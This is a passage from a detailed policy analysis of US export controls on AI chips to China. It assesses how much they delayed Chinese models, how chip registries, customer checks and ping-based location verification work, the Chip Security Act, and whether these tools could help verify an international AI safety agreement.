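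DeepSeek's success mainly tested the first version of the rules. It trained V3 on a chip that the October 2022 thresholds allowed, and the 2023 rule didn't affect chips that Chinese companies already owned. Its success is good evidence that the loophole mattered and that clever engineering can make up for some missing compute, but weaker evidence of what a year or two without new Nvidia chips would do. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply the same savings to far more hardware. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that Chinese models were still about six months behind American ones almost two years later. 80,000 Hours is an effective altruist group with a stake in this dispute, but Epoch AI's index gives nearly the same gap.

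### Rules that kept changing

The years after DeepSeek did not provide the better test they should have, because Washington changed the rules too often for anyone to compare a period of strict controls with a period of loose ones.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have covered the countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, days before companies had to comply. It formally remained a regulation until BIS repealed it in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

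Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell it to China, which stopped the sales, but it reversed the decision in July. By August, when Nvidia made its revenue-sharing deal with the administration, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. CSIS counted 1.9 million H20s and related chips for 2024 and 2025 on the assumption that planned deliveries would go ahead, so its total for China may be too high.

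In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about as powerful as the H100 and has more memory. The January 2026 rule barred exports that would reduce the supply to American customers and capped sales to China at half the number shipped to buyers in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing records that a House committee released, reports that Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026.

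If each chip did the work of one H100, the approved chips would equal 19 per cent of IFP's estimate of China's total compute in October 2026, and the requested chips 74 per cent. Companies may have asked for more than they expected to get, but the requests still suggest that Chinese buyers wanted far more American compute than they could obtain.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing restricts imports of the H200 to push companies towards domestic chips. It let in the first deliveries only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American allowance, thought to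 be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending in late October. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia had sold all 600,000 that quarter, each would have brought in at most $4,000, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have booked most of the sales in other quarters, or the count of waiting chips may be wrong.

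Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast, but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The American policy allowing the sales was still in force. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the US president wanted to loosen it further and had suggested that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years.

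The remote access rule took effect two days later. Companies that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and made it harder for chip factories to assume that a customer's design is exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will judge applications case by case and has listed no criteria. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. In December 2026, the government was restricting rented chips more tightly than ever, while its policy on selling chips to China was looser than in 2023. In *Recursive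 Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between using the controls to bargain and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Some critics think the controls helped Huawei more than they hurt it. Chinese customers have largely switched to domestic chips, as CSIS warned in 2022. Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip purchases was about 95 per cent before the ban. James reported that by August 2026 domestic chips dominated the market, and that the first H200s had come too late for Nvidia to win it back.

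Huawei's phone business is an earlier example. The first Trump administration's sanctions cut Huawei off from American chips and software, and commentators called them lethal. Huawei wrote its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and in 2023 sold the phone described earlier, which has a 7-nanometre Chinese processor. According to CSIS, Huawei is also trying to remove American components from the whole chip supply chain, including design software. CSIS adds that Huawei reportedly has a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and aims for volume production in 2027, which would break ASML's monopoly, though prototypes of such machines are a long way from reliable factory tools.

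Scarce compute may also have improved Chinese software. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says that Chinese firms responded to the export restrictions with their own innovations. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models need less compute to run, so China can gather industrial data and build AI advantages in manufacturing even if the controls on training compute succeed. Those advantages would matter greatly for economic competition, but less to a donor who worries about the most capable models, since using AI in factories doesn't bring a laboratory to the frontier.

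Defenders of the controls reply that China's drive for its own chip industry began with the national policy of 2014. The Made in China 2025 plan, published a year later, aimed for 70 per cent of core components and materials to come from domestic suppliers by 2025. SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips in 2022, before the October controls. Defenders therefore argue that the controls only took away foreign help that China already meant to stop needing. Beijing's reluctance in 2026 to admit the H200, an American chip it could have had, fits this argument.

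The reply is right about the government but leaves out the companies. After eight years of industrial policy, Chinese technology companies still bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia, because Nvidia's were better. The controls forced them to buy from Huawei, which official targets had failed to do. The controls may also partly explain Beijing's attitude to the H200, since Washington has cut off chips several times and Beijing has reason to distrust an offer to sell them again.

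Both sides can be right, because Huawei's market share rises when Nvidia leaves a market, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. The backfire claim is strongest if Huawei will soon produce as much compute as Nvidia would have sold. The evidence for 2026 is against that, since memory is in short supply and Huawei's total output is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The restrictions on equipment and memory seem to have prevented the worst of the backfire, as CSET's early papers predicted. This judgement could change if Chinese factories solve the memory problem by 2030, partly with money from the customers Huawei gained after 2022.

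### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a similar system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It kept lists of military and dual-use technology that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares CoCom with the controls on China and finds reasons for pessimism.

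CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War system of export controls, did not stop all sales of restricted technology to the Soviet Union. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators learned that the Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them. The list of controlled goods also kept growing, which made the rules harder to enforce and annoyed the allies. The article predicts the same problems with China, which is more capable than the Soviet Union was and trades far more with America's allies.

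The best-known estimate of the delay comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work. In 1978 he estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and he didn't say how much of the lead the controls had caused. Soon afterwards the CIA concluded that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was only "probably" an important constraint.

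The article attributes most of the Soviet lag to the Soviet economy, which couldn't absorb or spread the technology it did get. China's companies can, so the same leak should help China more. But the comparison leaves out how often the technology must be replaced. A Soviet engineer could use a stolen milling machine for decades, while an AI laboratory needs a new and larger supply of chips every year or two. This favours the present controls, because smugglers have to keep succeeding on a growing scale.

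### How long the delay has been

The controls have probably delayed China's best models by two to seven months. Both ends of that range depend on assumptions about how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

The upper end equals the full average lag since 2023. The controls can't have slowed China by more than that unless it would have taken the lead without them, and no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Using Amodei's looser figure of six to 12 months would put the upper end higher.

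The lower end of the range comes from comparing spending. Goldman Sachs projected that the biggest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and the biggest Chinese ones about $102 billion, according to Heffernan, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If Chinese companies could buy the same chips at the same prices as American ones but spent no more than they do now, the gap in compute would shrink from about 16 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. On IFP's conversion, that would reduce the American lead from compute from 13 months to nine and a half. The controls would then account for three and a half months of that lead, or a little under two after accounting for distillation.

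This calculation is rough because it mixes spending on all AI infrastructure with compute for training. It also assumes that Chinese companies would not have spent more if they could have bought better chips. Their requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that they would have, so the true figure is probably above two months. It is probably also below seven months, because Chinese companies had less capital than American ones regardless of the controls. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan named both capital and compute as limits on China's AI industry.

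The delay in computing power is longer. The total gap equals one to two years of growth, and the controls may explain between a quarter and most of it. The gap limits how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, even when their best model is only months behind.

Either delay could grow. ChinaTalk says the remote access rule would add six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it, and Mint quotes the historian Chris Miller as saying that even half-hearted enforcement would bring "a pretty big shift". But the rule exempts chips used for social media and some other commercial purposes, and the crackdown could lead to chips in Malaysia being smuggled instead of rented. The first evidence should come after the February deadline for existing providers to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers.

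## How chip-tracking and enforcement tools work

A ban on selling chips to China works only if the chips stay with the buyers BIS approved, and a limit on rented compute works only if data centres know who their customers are. Officials in Washington can't observe either directly. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A company legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, and a distributor or shell company then sends them on in shipments of a handful to 10,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, and traced them to "our customers' customers' customer", according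 to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Since 2023, researchers at safety-funded think tanks have proposed ways to track chips after their first sale. These proposals are closer to what the donors asked for than the chip bans are. Luke Muehlhauser's 2023 list of policy ideas left out chip export controls but included a register of chip owners and security features on advanced chips.

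| Tool | What officials learn from it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Proposal, with partial reporting in a few places |
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Site inspections | Whether the chips are in their racks | In use, with few inspectors |
| Location verification | Whether a chip is near a known server | Nvidia's software is in use, but no law requires it |
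| Operating licences and usage reports | Whether a chip may run, and how much it has computed | Proposals that build on features of existing chips |

### Registries and inspections

Grunewald and Michael Aird recommended a chip registry in *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, which IAPS published in October 2023. In this kind of registry, the seller records each advanced chip's serial number, buyer and location, and anyone who resells the chip reports the new owner. An inspector can then pick chips from the registry, visit the listed owners and ask to see the chips. The registry relies on owners' reports, so it can't show by itself that a chip is where it should be. But if a chip is missing, its listed owner has to explain why.

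The American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows what information officials lack without a chip registry. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's disclosures to the US government understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips. Both findings appear in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a repost of news coverage. Neither proves that any chips went to China, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. With a registry, BIS could have looked up who sold Megaspeed the November shipment.

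No country has a full registry of advanced AI chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access creates a small part of one. It newly requires licences in five countries, including Malaysia, but American companies that receive advanced chips there are exempt and must report monthly, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

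A registry also needs inspectors, and BIS has very few. Grunewald and Aird wanted Congress to increase BIS's budget. In 2025, CNAS researchers noted that a single BIS officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region many smuggled chips pass through. The grant to the Institute for Security and Technology paid for work on this shortage.

The number of inspectors matters because smugglers divert whole shipments, so the missing chips are concentrated among a few owners. If 5 per cent of a country's chips had gone missing evenly across all owners, an inspector who checked 60 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But if two of the country's 100 data centres were fronts, an inspector who visited ten at random would have a 19 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. Fifty visits would raise the chance to 75 per cent. One officer can't make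 50 visits in each of a dozen countries, so BIS needs a way to decide where to look first.

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would check customers' sites after delivery, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalties for customers who refuse. A refusal can still be informative. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Company inspections are weak because the inspector loses a customer whenever it finds something wrong.

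### Customer checks by cloud providers

Inspectors may find every chip in its rack and still miss that a Chinese company is using the chips over the internet. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a remedy in an October 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. They wanted companies that rent out very large amounts of compute to follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks. These companies would collect proof of each customer's identity and ownership, keep records, and report the riskiest cases to the government.

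The November 2026 rule applies part of this idea to customers from China and about 20 other places. BIS placed the duty mainly on chip suppliers. A supplier must ask a foreign data centre whether any customer is Chinese or has a Chinese parent company, and keep records of the data centre's own checks, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Otherwise, a supplier counts as knowing of a forbidden use if it is aware that one is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

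BIS also tried to close gaps by adding together the compute in linked data centres when it applies the threshold, and by covering customers that train models for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster points out that a data centre needs a licence when it takes on a large Chinese customer, even if it bought its chips years earlier and took no part in the original export.

The threshold of about 750 H100s still leaves room for serious work. DeepSeek's V3 training run took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute at about the same speed as H100s, so 750 H100s could do it in about five months. That is slow for a frontier company, and the estimate excludes the experiments that come before a final run, but 750 chips would be enough to train a model that drew wide attention in the industry in early 2025.

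Customer checks also depend on documents that the customer supplies, and the provider learns who is renting the chips but not necessarily what they are doing with them. The rule's legal basis is also in doubt. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over rented compute, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale notes that BIS has now acted without one. A company could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

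According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury had been the strongest opponent of broad controls in 2022. Nvidia also resisted customer checks before it accepted them. In January 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials that a requirement to know cloud customers before shipping H200s to China would kill the deal, according to a Semafor report that Freedom Bunker relays. The officials wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed for a threshold of tens of thousands. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies. In November Nvidia said it was carrying out the new rule and would support a law to back it.

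### Location verification by reply time

In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS compared ways to check where a chip is and favoured timing its replies to a server. This method needs a chip that can prove its identity, a trusted server at a known place (a "landmark") and an accurate clock. Good Ventures had begun to fund IAPS directly in January 2024.

Each chip holds a secret key that its maker can vouch for. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and that the chip signed it after the server sent the number. Many current AI chips can already identify themselves this way. Grunewald says researchers have demonstrated the technique for security purposes on Nvidia's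 H100.

The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. That limit holds whatever equipment carries the signal. Internet traffic mostly goes through optical fibre, where light covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the estimate to 1,000 km. The chip is probably closer still, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

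Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A round trip through fibre takes at least 3 milliseconds, so an honest owner with a reasonable connection can answer within 10 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Round trip | Farthest possible, at the speed of light | Farthest through fibre | Is Hainan ruled out? |
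|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only if the signal went through fibre |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | No |

A chip that replies after 40 milliseconds could be in Hainan, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network, a roundabout cable route or a busy computer, so the delay doesn't show that it is in China. A quick reply does prove that a chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light. The test can therefore clear some chips and give BIS a list of the rest, but someone has to visit the data centre to find out why those chips replied slowly. This is still much better than choosing sites at random. If the test cleared 90 of the 100 data centres in the earlier example and left both fronts among the other ten, inspectors would find both by visiting those ten.

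The method works less well close to a border. If a data centre is 150 km from China, a reply has to arrive within 1 millisecond to rule out China, even if the landmark is beside the data centre. The method also needs landmarks in the right places and chips that are online, and some operators keep their chips off the internet for good security reasons. Location checks can't replace customer checks, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rents would pass every time.

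The system doesn't seem expensive to build. CSET concluded in September 2026 that the timing method was the cheapest way to meet the location requirement before Congress, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The same report calls the method the hardest to evade.

### Limits and reports built into the chip

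The most ambitious proposals would have the chip itself enforce a rule. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made the best-known case for this in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024. CNAS had a Good Ventures grant for AI governance at the time. RAND, which had money from the same donors, published a working paper on similar mechanisms that month.

One mechanism is an operating licence. The chip contains a security module, a small protected processor that controls whether the rest of the chip can run. The government or the maker issues a digital licence for a specific chip and a set amount of use. The module checks that the licence is genuine and has not run out, and if either check fails, the chip slows down or stops. A chip that disappeared from Malaysia would therefore slow down or stop after its last licence ran out, even if nobody found it. The RAND paper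 describes a version that needs no internet connection, because an operator can load the licence by hand.

RAND's researchers also proposed limiting which chips can work together, an idea they called a "fixed set". Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. A chip that can make fast connections only to a fixed group, such as the others in its server, is still useful to a hospital or university but works poorly in a large training cluster. BIS tried to achieve much the same result in 2022 by limiting connection speeds, but its limit applied to all of a chip's connections. A fixed set would let a chip work at full speed inside its group and restrict only larger clusters.

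A third possibility is a usage report. The security module counts the operations the chip has performed and signs the total, which the owner can pass to a regulator. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers often use for training, so 20,000 of them would need about 58 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Totals from all of an owner's chips would show whether the owner could have done a training run of that size. But they wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, and they are complete only if the owner declares every chip.

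Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that much of the necessary technology already exists. iPhones use protected hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Apple and Google protect these devices mainly against outsiders, but an export control has to work against the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip, years to study it and possibly a government's resources. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore wanted more research and testing before governments relied on such mechanisms. In December 2026 no government required operating licences or usage reports on AI chips.

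The mechanisms could also cause problems even if they work. Anyone who stole the key that signs the permits could switch off data centres around the world. Foreign buyers may not want chips that Washington can disable, and would have a reason to buy Huawei's instead. After American politicians called for location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia denied that they did.

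### What Nvidia opposed and what it built

In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Former congressional staff members told Semafor that Nvidia told staff the same year that it couldn't build location tracking. They recalled the company saying that tracking would need entirely new technology, be easy to fool and make chips more vulnerable to hackers. One said a committee spent six months undoing what Nvidia had told other offices. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers".

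By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. It estimates the location from the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, the principle Brass and Aarne had recommended. An Nvidia official said its estimates were about as precise as those of other internet services. Installing it was optional, and it would work first on the Blackwell generation, which has stronger means of verifying a chip's identity than earlier generations. Nvidia now calls the product Fleet Intelligence.

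In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, still described the tracking requirements before Congress as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

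Nvidia's early claim that tracking chips required new technology looks wrong, since it had a working product within months. Its claim about reliability is harder to dismiss, because customers install the software willingly to look after their own chips, and it hasn't had to work against an owner who wants to hide them.

Nvidia changed course in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to run Fleet Intelligence so that BIS could audit their chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Bloomberg reported a discrepancy of about half that number at Megaspeed alone. The requirement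 is also only company policy, so Nvidia can change it when the political pressure eases.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The Chip Security Act would legally require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga were among the sponsors of a House version. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

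The bill's main requirement became looser. An amendment Huizenga filed in August 2025 would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The text the committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether anyone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The options for this mechanism include periodic inspections of the buyer's site and timing checks.

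An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists widely different options. Under one, an American company that keeps secure control of the chips can periodically certify that it still has them all. Another is "Ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server", which matches the IAPS design almost word for word. This is some evidence that the research reached Congress, although network engineers used the word "landmark" for this method long before IAPS existed. Commerce will decide which options are good enough, so the Act could require anything from automatic checks on every chip to a yearly written certification.

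Commerce couldn't use the Act to make companies disable chips. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a mechanism, such as a kill switch or geofencing, that hinders a chip's functions. A company could still add one, or Congress could require one in another law. Foster plans to propose such a law in 2027, Infobae reports. His bill would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. It would be the first attempt to write something like the CNAS proposal into law.

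The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that tracking would let BIS approve more exports, because it could trust buyers in countries where it must now either refuse sales or risk diversion. It is reasonable to think this would benefit American industry and countries such as Malaysia. It is less clear that it would lengthen the American lead over China, since the extra chips would be abroad and Chinese companies might rent some of them in amounts below the threshold.

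In July 2026 the Senate's managers planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to agree. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the three bills had changed little in the negotiations. Before they could become law, both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

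The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and leave the H200 under case-by-case review. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing export rule changes and limit Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would have American officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing machines already in China, so ASML and others could do the work with American permission.

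Nvidia's lobbying helped remove an earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defence package. The bill would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. In 2026 Nvidia said it was working with Congress on limits.

If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the tracking requirement. Under the March wording, the requirement would apply to a chip when someone exports or transfers it. Chips that are already in foreign data centres and stay there would seem to go untracked unless their owners install the software, either voluntarily or because Nvidia insists.

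## Whether tools built against China can serve safety

Donors who fear losing control of AI have little reason to care whether a few thousand more chips reach China, but they might still want to pay for chip tracking if governments could later use it to check compliance with an AI safety agreement. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) make this argument for IAPS in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They think export enforcement lets officials test methods that a wider agreement would need, and that the work also makes the controls harder to evade in the meantime.

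### What an agreement would have to check

If the United States and China agreed not to release any very large model until it had passed tests for dangerous abilities, each would worry that the other was cheating, since a country that held back alone would fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the checking into four jobs. Inspectors would confirm that each laboratory had trained its declared models in the way it said, that those models had passed the tests, that the declared data centres had done no secret work, and that no secret data centres existed. All four checks would need to be strong, because a cheat would choose whichever was easiest to beat.

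To do these jobs, inspectors would need a count of the chips in every country, proof of what large clusters compute, and equipment that both sides trust. The agreement would also have to cover every leading developer.

Companies have made about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI has already linked 15.7 million of them to a named owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres had located only 15 per cent of the chips.

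Governments can look for hidden data centres from above because large ones need conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software analysing satellite images found every data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and missed every smaller one in its sample. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or a supermarket. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, so an agreement would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, whereas BIS's rule on rented compute begins at about 750.

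Inspectors who know where a cluster is still don't know what it is doing. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to find out. Inspectors could re-run randomly chosen pieces of a declared training run and compare the results. They could measure the chips' electricity use and check that the declared work accounts for all of it, or put devices on the cables between chips to sample the traffic. They would have to do this without learning the model's weights or training methods, which are what a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make these checks work, but engineers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of the necessary tools.

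Chinese officials would fear that checking equipment made by an American company spied on them, and American officials would fear that equipment made by Huawei gave false readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance that nobody has tampered with a chip if the opponent is highly capable.

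Their own design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes a fingerprint of all the traffic. An optical splitter sends the fingerprints to the inspector and an identical copy to the data centre's owner, so the owner can see that the device is sending nothing else. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. The device would make it very hard to get the results of secret work out over the cables, but it wouldn't directly stop the work. It hasn't been built, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few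 months.

### What export enforcement supplies

The table compares these needs with the tools that American officials had, or were close to getting, in December 2026.

| An agreement needs | Export enforcement supplies | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who can count chips and spot fakes | Site visits, serial-number checks, experience of smugglers' tricks | Yes |
| Chips that can prove their identity and rough location | Nvidia's software, on some chips abroad | Partly: only for chips with an American maker |
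| A count of chips in every country | Sales records, export licences, monthly reports from American companies in five countries | Partly: omits chips in the United States and most Chinese-made chips |
| Discovery of hidden clusters | Smuggling investigations and trade records | Partly: investigators look for American chips in the wrong place |
| Proof of what large clusters compute | The customer's identity and the amount of compute rented | No |
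| Checks that both sides trust | American inspectors and American-run servers | No |
| Coverage of every leading developer | Limits on what Chinese developers can buy or rent | No |

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods of checking exports. Of the six that check where chips are, they rate three highly effective: site inspections, timing checks and requests to send in a chip. Only two check what a customer uses the chips for, one rated "medium" and the other "low". Even the better one, an audit of how much capacity a cloud company gave each customer, would not show whether the customer had trained a dangerous model. Export officials mostly need to know who has a chip, so they have had little reason to develop ways of checking what it computes.

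A registry of exported chips would miss most of the world's advanced AI clusters, because they are in the United States. American rules also give BIS little information about Chinese-made chips in China, which IFP expects to supply about a third of the country's AI compute in 2027. The draft treaty would instead start its count from the sales records of all the main manufacturers, including Nvidia and Huawei.

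### The case that the tools carry over

Supporters of transfer argue that enforcement would create registries, trained staff and secure hardware that an agreement could take over, and that governments would otherwise have to build all of this in a crisis. They don't claim that enforcement would deliver a finished system.

The strongest part of the argument is the experience staff gain, because people learn how others cheat only by catching them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set up dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers for inspectors, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors who learn to switch on the machines and examine the stickers could use that knowledge under any agreement.

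The International Atomic Energy Agency learned a similar lesson after it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It had concentrated on checking the facilities that countries declared, and it then began to consider everything it knew about a country. BIS could use the same method by combining trade records, site visits and timing checks, if it had the staff. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap.

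Export controls might also make an agreement easier to negotiate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, point out that controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But they add that the United States might not need an agreement if strong controls and good security for model weights kept its lead, since it could then regulate frontier AI by domestic law. A government that believed this would have less reason to make its enforcement tools acceptable to China.

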